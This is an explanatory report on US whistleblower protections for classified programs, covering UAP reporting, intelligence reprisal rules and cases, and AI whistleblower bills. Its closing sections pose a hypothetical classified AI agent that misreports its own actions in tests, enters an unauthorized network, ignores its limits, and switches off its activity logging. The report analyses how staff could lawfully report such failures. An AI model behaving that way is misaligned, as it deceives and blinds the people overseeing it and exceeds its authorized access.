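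In July 2023, Grusch told a House Oversight subcommittee that the government had for decades run a secret program to recover and copy such craft. He said he had learned this from other officials and had been refused access to the program himself. He offered to give details in a closed session, but the subcommittee was not part of any committee that normally oversees special access programs. The ICIG privately briefed some members in January 2024, who came away with different views of the claims.

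The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates unidentified objects, published the first volume of a historical review in March 2024. It found no evidence that the government or any company had recovered or copied extraterrestrial technology. The office concluded that some of the programs its interviewees had named did not exist and that others were real secret programs unrelated to extraterrestrial technology. One of the named programs, Kona Blue, was a proposal that the Department of Homeland Security had rejected.

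The review is much stronger evidence than Grusch's testimony. The office could check specific programs, while Grusch publicly relied on what others had told him and produced no documents or physical evidence. But the office's director reports to the deputy secretary of defense and the DNI's principal deputy, according to FindLaw, so the department was partly investigating itself. The public also cannot examine the secret programs that the office says witnesses misunderstood, so anyone who already suspects the department of hiding something has little reason to change their mind.

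As an outside check, Congress ordered the Comptroller General to brief congressional leaders and the defense and intelligence committees every six months on the office's progress with the review and its compliance with the law. These briefings can help lawmakers judge the work, but they do not let the public settle the dispute.

### The channel for unidentified phenomena

Congress created a special reporting channel for "unidentified anomalous phenomena" in December 2022, after Grusch had filed his complaint. The law follows the U.S. Code's *Support for and oversight of Unidentified Aerial Phenomena Task Force*. The channel covers sightings and any related government or contractor program, including programs to recover, test or copy materials. The secretary of defense runs it through the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, using staff with suitable clearances.

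A report made through this channel can lawfully include secrets from a special access program, and the person reporting does not have to work out who has access to the program. Nondisclosure agreements do not apply to the report. The law treats it as complying with the classification order and the rules on nuclear secrets, and as not violating the laws against disclosing classified information. The law also bans agencies and contractors from retaliating against the person, including by suspending or revoking a security clearance.

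The office's staff must then determine whether the report concerns a restricted program that nobody has "explicitly and clearly reported" to the defense or intelligence committees. If they determine that it does, the secretary must tell those committees and the party leaders of both chambers within 72 hours. The law also required agencies and contractors to search for relevant secrecy agreements and give copies to the office. The office had to brief Congress on them every year through fiscal year 2026.

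The channel's best feature as a model for other secret programs is that it settles the reporter's legal position in advance. In the Gray Heron case, a contractor's engineer would not have to reconcile the contractor law, her secrecy agreement and the department's instruction. The channel is also more useful than a bare ban on reprisals because it gives the reporter someone who can receive the information.

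The rule on notifying Congress would need more changes. The 72 hours begin only when officials determine that a program was unreported, and the law sets no deadline for that decision, so an official could delay notice to Congress without missing the deadline, much as the DNI can delay security guidance under the ICWPA. The law is also unclear about whether a waived program counts as reported when only the committees' leaders know about it.

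A larger problem is that the rule applies only when the program itself has been hidden from the committees. If the department had properly told the committees about Gray Heron but concealed the abort failures, a similar law would not require the secretary to tell them anything more. A version for weapons programs should require notice when a credible report reveals a serious danger that the committees do not know about, even if they know about the program.

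Reports should also go to someone independent of the secretary of defense, who controls the present channel. Employees now have no right to go to Congress if the office that receives their report does nothing. The department's inspector general would be a better recipient, but the law would have to keep the secretary, who can stop an inquiry, from blocking the notice to Congress. A president who accepts OLC's view of classified information would probably object to that limit. The present law partly avoids the dispute by having the secretary, who answers to the president, send the notice.

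## What happens to people who use these channels?

Intelligence employees who report a problem through approved channels have had legal protection from punishment since 2012, and contractors' employees have had similar protection since 2018. Inspectors general and agency heads decide whether a punishment was a reprisal, and an employee who disagrees with them generally cannot sue. Few claims succeed. Reprisal laws cover only jobs and clearances, not criminal investigations. In 2007, the FBI searched the homes of four people who had complained about an NSA data program in 2002, and prosecutors charged a fifth person who had helped investigators look into the complaint.

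### From a procedure to a ban on reprisal

The ICWPA did not ban reprisals against intelligence officers who complained. An officer who lost a job for complaining could only report the reprisal as a new urgent concern. *Intelligence Whistleblower Protections* (Berry, 2014) notes that the act offered no way to get the job back. In 2010 Congress banned reprisals against people who complain to the ICIG, but according to DeVine, it gave no guidance on how to apply the ban.

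President Obama issued the first detailed rules protecting whistleblowers with access to classified information in October 2012, in Presidential Policy Directive 19. Congress put much of the directive into law in the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2014. In Directive 120, also issued in 2014, the Director of National Intelligence told agencies how to apply Obama's rules. Congress extended the legal protections to contractors in January 2018.

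| Measure | Who has protection | Punishment it bars | Who decides | Must the agency obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICWPA (1998) | Nobody, though employees and contractors may use the procedure | None | Nobody | Does not arise |
| Presidential Policy Directive 19 (2012) | Employees, except the FBI's | Action against a job or clearance | Agency inspector general, then possibly an outside panel | No |
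| Fiscal 2014 act | Employees; the FBI's for clearances only | Action against a job or clearance | Jobs: whoever the president chooses. Clearances: agency inspector general or ICIG | Only if the inspector general finds a clearance reprisal |
| Directive 120 (2014, revised 2016) | Employees; contractors and service members for clearances only | Action against a job or clearance | As under Obama's directive | Not if the finding comes from a panel |
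| Contractor amendment (2018) | Contractors' employees, including the FBI's | Action against a job or clearance | Broadly as under the 2014 act | Broadly as under the 2014 act |

Obama's directive bans a broad range of job reprisals, including dismissal, demotion, transfer, poor performance reviews and orders to undergo psychiatric testing. The main gaps in protection concern whom the employee told. The 2014 act protected employees from dismissal if they spoke directly to a member of an intelligence committee, but it protected their clearances only if they had gone to Congress through the ICWPA procedure. An agency could exploit this difference by revoking the clearance, because an intelligence officer cannot do the job without one.

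The 2014 act also didn't cover reports to most supervisors, although many people tell their boss about a problem first. Obama's directive did cover them, but a president can revoke a directive at any time. Congress added reports to supervisors to the law in the act for fiscal year 2022, which also banned threats of reprisal and wrote the outside panels into statute.

### One claim, from the agency to the panel

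Suppose the CIA runs Gray Heron, the hypothetical submarine program, and the engineer who reported the abort failures in March 2027 is a CIA employee. On June 1 the agency revokes her clearance. She has 90 days to appeal and does so on June 15. The law requires the agency to let her keep her employment status during the appeal where practicable, but she could no longer work on the program.

The CIA's inspector general investigates and has 180 days, until December 12, to report to the director. If the inspector general finds a reprisal, the 2014 act says the director "shall" correct it by putting her, as nearly as practicable, in the position she would have held without the reprisal. The correction can include up to $300,000 in damages.

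If the inspector general finds no reprisal, she has 60 days to seek an outside review, and she asks the ICIG for one on January 3, 2028. The ICIG can choose whether to convene a panel, and Berry lists no deadline for deciding. A panel consists of the ICIG and two other inspectors general, chosen from those of the CIA and six departments. The inspector general whose decision is under review cannot serve on it. According to the ICIG, panels consider whether the original decision contained a clear error that might have changed the result.

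If the ICIG convenes the panel on March 1, it has until August 28 to decide. The CIA director then has 90 days, until November 26, to say what the agency will do. By then the engineer would have spent almost 18 months without a clearance, even if every official met every deadline.

She could also win before the panel and still not get her clearance back. The panel can only recommend a remedy, which the director must "carefully consider" and may reject. If the director does not answer in time, the DNI must tell the president. A clearance finding by the CIA's own inspector general would therefore have helped her more than the same finding by three outside inspectors general. If the agency had fired her without touching her clearance, neither finding would have bound the director under Obama's directive.

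### No court, and an agency's defense

A whistleblower at an ordinary civilian agency can take a reprisal claim to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employees' appeals. The board can order the agency to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, and an employee who loses can appeal to a federal court. Intelligence employees have neither option. DeVine notes that the 2014 act's clearance provisions rule out both judicial review and private lawsuits.

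This leaves an employee stuck if the first investigation never ends. A CIA officer who sued under the alias James Pars complained in 2014 or 2015 that his superior at a base, apparently in Afghanistan, was taking staff on needless errands through areas under rocket fire. The CIA then sent him home early with a poor review. He filed a reprisal claim in April 2015 and still had no decision from the CIA's inspector general when he sued some 630 days later, so he could not appeal to a panel. The Daily Beast reported in 2018 that the Justice Department had asked the court to dismiss his case, arguing that Obama's directive gave nobody a right to sue.

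An agency can also win a clearance case by showing that it would more likely than not have taken the same action without the employee's disclosure. Some such defense is necessary, because an employee who reports wrongdoing may also have mishandled secrets, and a complaint should not make that employee impossible to remove. But the 2014 act requires inspectors general to give the "utmost deference" to an agency's judgment about threats to national security. In the Gray Heron case, the CIA could say that the engineer had become a security risk, and its inspector general would have to give that judgment great weight.

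An employee of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that a manager had taken eight actions in reprisal, ending in dismissal. The Intelligence Community Inspector General found that five of the eight came before the employee's disclosure, and that the employee had no evidence for two of the other three. The office concluded that management would have made the same decisions anyway. The timing is good evidence of that for five of the decisions. An agency's claim that it would have acted anyway is much harder to judge when the disclosure comes first and the agency then cites a vague loss of confidence, because the agency writes the performance reviews and security files that would support that claim.

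### How often do claims succeed?

The ICIG's office completed six reprisal investigations between October 2025 and March 2026. It rejected five claims and partly upheld one, from an employee of the DNI's office who alleged unpaid work and two denied promotions. Two of the rejected claims came from CIA employees who said the agency had punished them partly for using the urgent concern process. Four of the six cases had 2023 case numbers, so they took roughly two years or longer.

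The panels are slower still.

| Requests for a panel | October 2024 to March 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | 5 |
| Closed | 3 | 3 |
| Under evaluation | 27 | 28 |

No panel issued a decision in the earlier period. In the later one, the only open panel was still waiting for its members. At three closures every six months, the office would need more than four and a half years to clear the 28 requests, even if no new ones arrived. A former employee complained that an officer had wrongly refused to convene a panel. In February 2026 the ICIG moved the work to his legal office, partly to speed it up, but the March figures came too soon to tell whether the move helped.

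An earlier review by the ICIG's office covered more cases, but the office never published it. Poulsen (2018), in *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, described it from internal memoranda and interviews. Six inspectors examined how six intelligence offices handled reprisal claims from 2010 through 2016. Employees had made 190 allegations. The inspectors general investigated 61 of them and ruled 57 unsubstantiated. They upheld one, at the Defense Intelligence Agency, after 742 days.

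These figures can't prove that the system is as bad as "one in 190" suggests, because 129 of the allegations were never investigated. Among the 61 that were, the success rate was still below 2 percent. The low rate of investigation may not be limited to reprisal claims. GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) counted 5,794 complaints of all kinds to six intelligence inspectors general over two years, which led to 960 investigations, or about one in six. The rate for reprisal claims in the earlier review was higher, at about one in three. But Obama's directive gave people with reprisal claims a right to a review, which someone who reports a colleague's false timesheet does not have.

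The review has other weaknesses. It covers almost three years before Obama's directive, so it is not a clean test of whether the directive worked. Pars, one of the six inspectors, did not tell his superiors that he was suing the CIA over the same kind of claim. Wayne Stone, the acting ICIG, removed him in April 2017 and halted the review the next day. According to one source, Pars had written the memorandum with the harshest published conclusion, that complainants had a "minimal chance" of a timely and complete decision.

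His conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust that wording, but a weaker reason to distrust the counts, which came from the agencies' own records. Rob Johnson, a former deputy ICIG, broadly confirmed the findings and said that one inspector could hardly have distorted the numbers. According to a memorandum, the review also faced pressure in the other direction when the ICIG's general counsel suggested at the outset that a positive conclusion would help preserve the protections under the next president. Stone could have replaced Pars and had someone check his work. Instead he stopped the review, which left Congress without an official version of the figures.

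These statistics don't show how many rejected claims were true. Some employees mistake ordinary bad reviews for reprisals, and some agencies hide real reprisals well. But an employee deciding whether to speak would see that almost nobody wins and that even a winning case can take two years.

### George Ellard and the first panel

The first reprisal claim to reach an outside panel was against George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general. An NSA employee said Ellard had retaliated after the employee reported wasteful spending on a conference. The Department of Defense inspector general rejected the claim, but in 2016 the panel reversed that decision and found that Ellard had retaliated.

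POGO reported that December that NSA director Michael Rogers had given Ellard notice of termination, which Ellard could contest. The Daily Beast wrote in 2018 that Rogers had fired him. Either way, the panel's finding had an effect because an agency head chose to act on it. Without the panel, the Department of Defense decision would have stood.

The case may have made the system less popular with the people who run it. Irvin McCullough of the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, said that inspectors general had expected the first case to concern a manager and disliked seeing one of their own accused. McCullough is an advocate whose father was the ICIG at the time, so he may have known well how inspectors general felt, but he may not have been neutral. His remark points to a difficulty with the panels, on which inspectors general may have to rule against their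 colleagues.

### The Trailblazer complaint

In the years around 2001, the NSA was looking for a way to sift the growing volume of phone and internet traffic it collected. Its leaders chose Trailblazer, a large project run mainly by contractors, over ThinThread, a cheaper system that a small team inside the agency had already built. ThinThread included privacy protections for Americans.

William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, three NSA veterans who favored ThinThread, retired in late 2001. In September 2002 they complained to the Department of Defense inspector general that Trailblazer was wasting money. Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA as a House intelligence committee staffer, joined them. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, did not sign the complaint but gave the investigators information from inside the agency.

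The inspector general's audit, finished in December 2004, largely supported their complaint about waste. It found that the NSA was using resources inefficiently and might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost more. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by press estimates. The audit came too late to save most of that money, and the public could not read even a heavily redacted version until 2011.

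In July 2007 FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark to find out who had told the *New York Times* about the NSA's warrantless surveillance program. Prosecutors never charged any of the four. Agents searched Drake's home that November. He had been in contact with a *Baltimore Sun* reporter who wrote about the NSA's troubled projects, but he said he had given her only unclassified information.

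A grand jury indicted Drake in April 2010 on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents at home. He faced up to 35 years in prison. His lawyers argued that some of the papers were copies of material he had gathered for the inspector general. In June 2011, shortly before trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community service and criticized the government for leaving him under threat of prison for so long.

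Whether the complaint caused the searches is hard to prove. Officials had a real leak to investigate, and people who had criticized the NSA's handling of Americans' data were obvious suspects. Drake's contact with a reporter also gave prosecutors a reason unrelated to the audit to investigate him. But John Crane, a former senior official in the Department of Defense inspector general's office, alleged that colleagues there had helped expose Drake to the Justice Department and had destroyed documents that could have helped his defense. In 2016 the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, found enough in the allegation about the documents to call for an investigation. If Crane was right that his colleagues helped expose Drake, then Drake became a suspect partly because he had used the proper channel.

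The rules adopted since 2012 might have protected Drake's job and clearance while he was talking only to the inspector general, but they do not bar the FBI from searching complainants' homes or prosecutors from charging them.

### Lawyers' clearances and the dismissals of 2025

A whistleblower who wants to report secret information needs a lawyer who is allowed to hear it. Pars had to find a lawyer who had a security clearance or could get one, and the lawyer for the employee who complained about Gabbard was still asking for access in 2026. An administration can therefore make it harder for whistleblowers to complain by acting against their lawyers.

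In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of more than a dozen people, most of them political opponents or former officials. They included Mark Zaid, who has represented intelligence employees for decades and was on the legal team of the 2019 complainant. Zaid sued in May. On December 23 Judge Amir Ali of the federal district court in Washington blocked the order as it applied to him, finding that Trump had probably punished him for representing clients against the government and denied him a fair process.

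The ruling is important because courts rarely interfere with clearances. But it was a preliminary injunction, which the government appealed, and it left agencies free to revoke Zaid's clearance for independent reasons through their normal procedures. It also could not make an agency give him access to a particular program. An agency that wanted to keep a lawyer away from a complaint could leave the lawyer's clearance in place and say he or she had no need to know.

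Dismissed intelligence officers won a narrower case in July 2026, when a divided federal appeals court upheld an order that the CIA and the DNI's office must let them appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The agencies had fired them over assignments on diversity and accessibility, not for reporting wrongdoing, so the ruling creates no right to sue over a reprisal. The order also didn't give them their jobs back. But it shows that a court will sometimes make an intelligence agency consider an employee's appeal, which could help a whistleblower whose agency refuses to do so.

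### Does weak protection drive people to leak?

Supporters of stronger protection often argue that employees who cannot report safely will go to the press. Their best-known example is Edward Snowden, who gave journalists a large collection of classified documents in 2013 while working at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. He said official channels offered contractors no protection, and he has pointed to Drake's treatment as a warning.

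President Obama replied that August that his directive had protected intelligence whistleblowers before the leak, so Snowden had other avenues. The NSA later released one email from Snowden to its lawyers, in which he asked about the ranking of laws and executive orders but reported no wrongdoing. In 2016 the House intelligence committee found no evidence that Snowden had officially tried to raise his concerns. Snowden maintains that he spoke to more than ten officials. Informal conversations might leave no record, but he has not produced evidence of them.

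Snowden was largely right about the law. The ICWPA procedure was open to him, but Obama's directive did not protect contractors' jobs, and Congress did not do so until 2018. The review system was barely in place even for employees. Agencies had 270 days to certify their procedures, and that deadline fell in July 2013, a month after the first stories appeared.

Better protection might not have stopped Snowden. His most famous disclosure was the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the intelligence committees already knew about and a special court had approved. A complaint would have gone to people who had accepted the program, while Snowden wanted the public to judge it. Ellard, then still the NSA's inspector general, said in 2014 that Snowden could have come to him, and that his office might have explained to Snowden what he had misunderstood. An employee convinced that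 a program was illegal would be unlikely to find that encouraging. Two years later, a panel found that Ellard himself had retaliated against a complainant.

Drake's case fits the argument better, because he used official channels for years before he contacted a reporter. But he may have gone to the press more out of frustration with the results than out of fear, since he had already taken the risk of speaking to investigators.

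The ICIG's hotline figures are a rough check on whether fear keeps people away from the official channels. Complaints rose from 149 in the six months to March 2024 to 318 in the six months to March 2026, a period when Trump dismissed inspectors general and acted against Zaid. The number should have fallen if fear were driving most people away. However, 101 of the 318 complaints came from private citizens and 111 from the DNI's office. Only 55 came from the CIA, the NSA and the three other large intelligence agencies combined, though their staff can also go to their own inspectors general. The turmoil may also have given people more to complain about.

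There is better evidence that fear silences people than that it makes them leak. The officers interviewed before the 1998 act named fear of punishment among their reasons for staying silent. However, inspectors general cannot count the people who stay silent, such as engineers who saw a test fail, while leaks eventually appear in newspapers and FBI files.

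## Could someone inside a classified AI program lawfully report a safety problem?

Someone inside a classified AI program could usually report a safety problem lawfully if they had evidence of a particular failure and took it to an inspector general who oversees the program. Someone who thinks the whole project is too dangerous has a much weaker claim, because the law treats most such objections as policy disagreements. Company staff without clearances are in the worst position, since they may notice a problem without knowing which program it affects. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed an AI whistleblower law, and the main bill would not authorize anyone to disclose classified information.

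### Four reports from one program

Amber Finch is a hypothetical program built around an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent breaks into foreign computer networks and copies files. Suppose that the CIA runs the program with a model from a commercial AI company, and that four CIA employees each want to report something:

- A tester knows that the agent gave false accounts of its own actions in six of 50 tests. Officials told the intelligence committees that it had passed its safety tests and left out the six.
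- An operator saw the agent enter a network it had no authorization to touch. Her supervisor told her not to log the event.
- A member of the safety team objects that managers put the agent into use after the team had advised them to wait.
- An engineer believes that nobody should build such an agent, because a later version could escape human control.

The tester has the best case. Under the ICWPA, an urgent concern includes willfully withholding an important fact about an intelligence activity from Congress, so she does not have to prove that the agent is dangerous. The CIA could answer that short briefings leave out most test results, and that the agent made errors but did not deceive anyone. Because a test record may not show that the agent meant to deceive, she would do better to report what the record contains than to call it deception. For example, she could report that the agent deleted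 a file and then stated that it had not. An earlier draft of the briefing that mentioned the six tests would help her even more, because it would suggest that somebody removed them on purpose.

The operator can report a serious problem in the operation of an intelligence activity, but how serious this one was depends on facts the missing log should have recorded. If the agent spent two seconds in an empty test network, the CIA could reasonably call the event a minor malfunction. If the agent entered an American hospital's network, the intrusion may have broken the law and endangered patients. The supervisor's instruction strengthens the operator's complaint in either case, particularly if the program's rules require a log.

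The safety team's complaint is harder to classify. The managers may have had the authority to accept the risk, in which case the team only disagreed with their decision. The complaint is much stronger if a binding rule required the team's approval, or if the managers hid the team's findings from the official who authorized the agent's use. Without either fact, the team member should report the evidence behind the team's advice, such as the agent ignoring its limits in one test out of eight, because an inspector general can check that. If the report says only that managers ignored the safety team, they can reply that the decision was theirs to make.

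The engineer's complaint would probably fail. Her best argument is that she is predicting physical harm rather than disagreeing with a policy, and that a danger does not become a policy question because officials accept it. But an opponent of almost any weapon could make the same argument, and an inspector general could not determine in 14 days whether future AI systems will escape human control. She can still argue against such agents in general to any member of Congress, as long as she reveals nothing secret about Amber Finch.

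Outside the intelligence agencies, much depends on whether a report reveals a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on how a government-led project to build very capable AI could operate safely, notes that this may be hard to prove because experts disagree about the risks of powerful AI, and the form and timing of those risks are hard to predict. The paper discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

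That test would protect the engineer, but also nearly every opponent of the program, because exposing a program usually makes it a little less likely to continue. A narrower test could require a reasonable belief that a particular defect or event creates a serious danger, even if nobody can say how likely the harm is. It would help the operator and the safety team without making every objection to AI a protected disclosure.

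| Report | Urgent concern? | Specific danger to the public? | Policy difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted test results | Probably | Perhaps, but the tester need not show it | No |
| Unlogged intrusion | Yes, if serious | Depends on the network | No |
| Overruled safety advice | Only with a broken rule, concealment or a serious defect | Yes, if the team identified a particular hazard | Possibly |
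| Whole project too dangerous | Probably not | Hard to prove | Probably |

### The same reports in a military program

If the Air Force ran Amber Finch as a special access program and used the agent to disable enemy radar, the ICWPA would not apply unless the work was also an intelligence activity. A civilian employee could take any of the four reports to the Department of Defense inspector general, but the legal arguments would change.

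The tester would no longer be able to rely on the rule that makes misleading Congress an urgent concern. She could argue that the briefing broke another law, because knowingly concealing an important fact from a congressional committee's investigation or review can be a crime. But a routine briefing may not count as either. She might do better to describe the omission as gross mismanagement, or to report the danger that the six tests revealed.

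The safety team would be better off in one respect than a team at the CIA, because the law for civilian employees can protect a team member who reports a lawful but dangerous policy decision. That law protects the team member's job but does not entitle the defense committees to receive the report.

Safety testers, the people most likely to find a safety problem, may also find it harder to prove a reprisal because reporting problems is part of their job. Lawyers call such reports "duty speech". According to a Senate announcement on Capitol Releases, some decisions have held whistleblowers who make them to a stricter standard than other whistleblowers. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would require them to prove only that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the action against them. The stricter standard may not cover a tester who looks for software defects rather than wrongdoing,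 but an agency could argue that it does.

More people may soon face these questions. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### AI company staff on classified contracts

If the employees who want to report work for the AI company instead, the right recipient depends on the company's customer. Cleared staff on a CIA contract can report under the ICWPA to the ICIG or the CIA's inspector general. Those on an Air Force contract should go to the Department of Defense inspector general.

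*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how to govern the most capable AI models, says that whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. It adds that public-sector protections sometimes apply to private staff when the government buys AI. That is true of Amber Finch, but staff on a military contract would still have weaker rights than the Air Force civilians working beside them, especially when disclosing classified evidence to Congress.

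Company staff have an advantage because some of their evidence may not be secret. The company may have tested the model before the government adapted it. If the model also gave false accounts of its actions in those tests, an engineer could report that behavior without mentioning Amber Finch. She should first ask the program's security officer whether the model's connection to the customer is classified, since an ordinary test record could become sensitive once she names the agency that uses the model.

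Whistleblower laws can leave outside evaluators unprotected. AI companies often let researchers from independent organizations test a model before release. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the federal bill, point out that these researchers work for neither the company nor the government. They contrast this with a 2013 law that protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors, even though those employees do not work directly for the government. One of the contractor laws might cover an evaluator on an Amber Finch subcontract, but an evaluator in an unpaid partnership with the company might not be covered by any of them.

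### Staff who see only part of the work

Imagine an engineer at the company who has no clearance and has never heard of Amber Finch. A cleared colleague asks her to train the model on a set of computer commands without saying why. During training, the model starts switching off the software that records its actions. She tells her manager, who instructs her to continue.

She can lawfully report the behavior inside the company and to an inspector general, because nothing she knows is obviously secret. But she may not know which inspector general to approach, because that depends on a customer whose name she does not know. She also cannot say whether the CIA is already using the model, so an official might treat the problem as an ordinary software fault. And she could not report the misleading briefing to Congress, because she would never learn of it.

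If she later finds a classified document that explains the work, the December 2024 change to the ICWPA lets her give it securely to an intelligence inspector general, but the change does not help if she never sees the evidence.

A presidential order of June 2026 could create more situations like hers. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett, it asks AI companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for government review before release and tells several agencies to develop a classified process for testing them. A company's safety staff may therefore be barred from reading the government's most worrying findings about a model they work on. They could report that their company had skipped its own tests but would struggle to report that it had ignored the government's findings.

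The table shows who could hear each report in the four settings.

| Who reports | Omitted test results | Unlogged intrusion | Overruled safety advice | Whole project too dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA employee | Inspector general, then the intelligence committees | The same, if serious | Inspector general; the committees only if it qualifies | Inspector general, with probably no duty to forward it |
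| Civilian in a military special access program | Department of Defense inspector general | Department of Defense inspector general | Department of Defense inspector general | The same, but likely to treat it as policy |
| Cleared company employee | The customer agency's inspector general, or the ICIG for intelligence work | The same | The same | The same, but likely to treat it as policy |
| Company employee without a clearance | Nobody in practice, because the employee never sees the briefing | Company managers or an inspector general, for the part the employee saw | The same | Any lawmaker, for a general argument without secrets |

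### What the federal bill would add

On May 15, 2025, Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like the bill Fox supported, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

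The bill would bar companies from punishing current or former employees and independent contractors for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. A violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Under the U.S. Senate text, workers could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress.

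The definitions cover some of the four reports better than others. If company officials had lied to Congress about the tests, the tester could report a violation of federal law. The unlogged intrusion would not count as a security vulnerability unless it exposed the model to theft, because that definition covers people acquiring the technology, not an agent exceeding its instructions. The operator would have to show that the agent or its managers had broken a law, or that the managers had failed to deal with a serious danger.

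The overruled safety advice fits the phrase about failing to respond appropriately quite well. But Gitau and colleagues want to delete that phrase because a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. An employer could then cite almost any response as a defense. Their worry is justified, but they somewhat overstate the burden. The bill also protects a worker who reasonably believes that the conduct is a violation, so a safety researcher would need good grounds for thinking the response inadequate but wouldn't have to prove it.

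The bill would give workers a remedy that intelligence employees lack. A worker could complain to the secretary of labor and, if no decision came within 180 days, could normally sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

But the bill protects only a "lawful act" and has no clause on classified information. An engineer who described Amber Finch to a representative without access could not rely on the bill's phrase "any Member of Congress", because a different law would make the disclosure unlawful. If she told the right inspector general instead, the disclosure might be lawful, but the bill does not list inspectors general by name, so she would have to argue that the office was a law enforcement agency. That would be hardest to argue for the ICIG, which has no law enforcement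 powers.

The bill also probably does not cover the CIA or the Air Force as employers. It defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, and courts normally assume that this word excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. Company employees would gain the most, but an agency could still end an employee's access to the program, and nothing in the bill requires the agency to restore a clearance. Even if a court ordered the company to rehire an engineer, she might not be allowed to do the job.

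A broader proposal is also before Congress. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft from June, included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft was later divided into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents and accept outside reviews (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, was rewriting it and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the rewritten version may have a better chance of passing than the original.

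### State laws and company policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk" to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

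On Amber Finch, SB 53 would mostly help with work the company did before the government became involved. The law excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A safety researcher in San Francisco could report that a commercial model had hidden its actions during testing if she reasonably thought this created a catastrophic risk. She could not rely on SB 53 to tell the attorney general how the CIA uses the model. The training engineer who sees the model disable its logging might not be covered, because assessing risk is not her job.

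New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Unlike California's law, it has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general labor law, which protects reports of legal violations and of substantial and specific dangers to the public. Neither state can authorize an official to receive classified federal information.

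The federal bill protects reports of federal violations but not state ones, according to Gitau and colleagues. An employee who reported only a breach of California's safety rules would need another basis for federal protection. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to cover AI-related state laws and reports made to state regulators and attorneys general. This would help people who work on unclassified models, but classified evidence would still have to go to someone authorized to see it.

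Company policies can help if they identify someone who can act. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, campaigns for other companies to publish theirs. But an ordinary company hotline is a poor channel for classified reports, because the person who answers may not have access to the program. A company with secret contracts should tell staff in advance which managers, lawyers and inspectors general can receive each kind of report. Otherwise an employee who follows the general policy could accidentally make an unauthorized disclosure.

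### What a nondisclosure agreement can and cannot stop

A company employee with a security clearance has usually signed two kinds of agreement. The company's agreement protects its business secrets and sometimes its reputation, while the government's protects classified information. The company may choose not to enforce its own agreement, but it cannot release the employee from the government's.

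Company agreements can put strong pressure on employees to stay silent. In a well-known 2024 case, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

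*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025) likewise argued that company agreements discourage disclosures to the government and Congress. The bill would stop employers from using contracts to take away the rights it creates. Gitau and colleagues think this would come too late for many people, because an employee who believes an unlawful clause is binding may never report a problem. They propose banning agreements that discourage protected reports, as a securities regulation already does for reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This is a sensible addition, since few engineers will pay a lawyer to check whether a threatening clause is enforceable.

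Federal law generally requires an agency's nondisclosure agreement to state that it does not override existing rights to communicate with Congress or report to an inspector general. The statement also preserves the employee's existing duties to protect classified information. An Amber Finch engineer can therefore go to an inspector general despite her agreement, but the agreement does not permit her to brief a journalist or a friend in the company's safety department.

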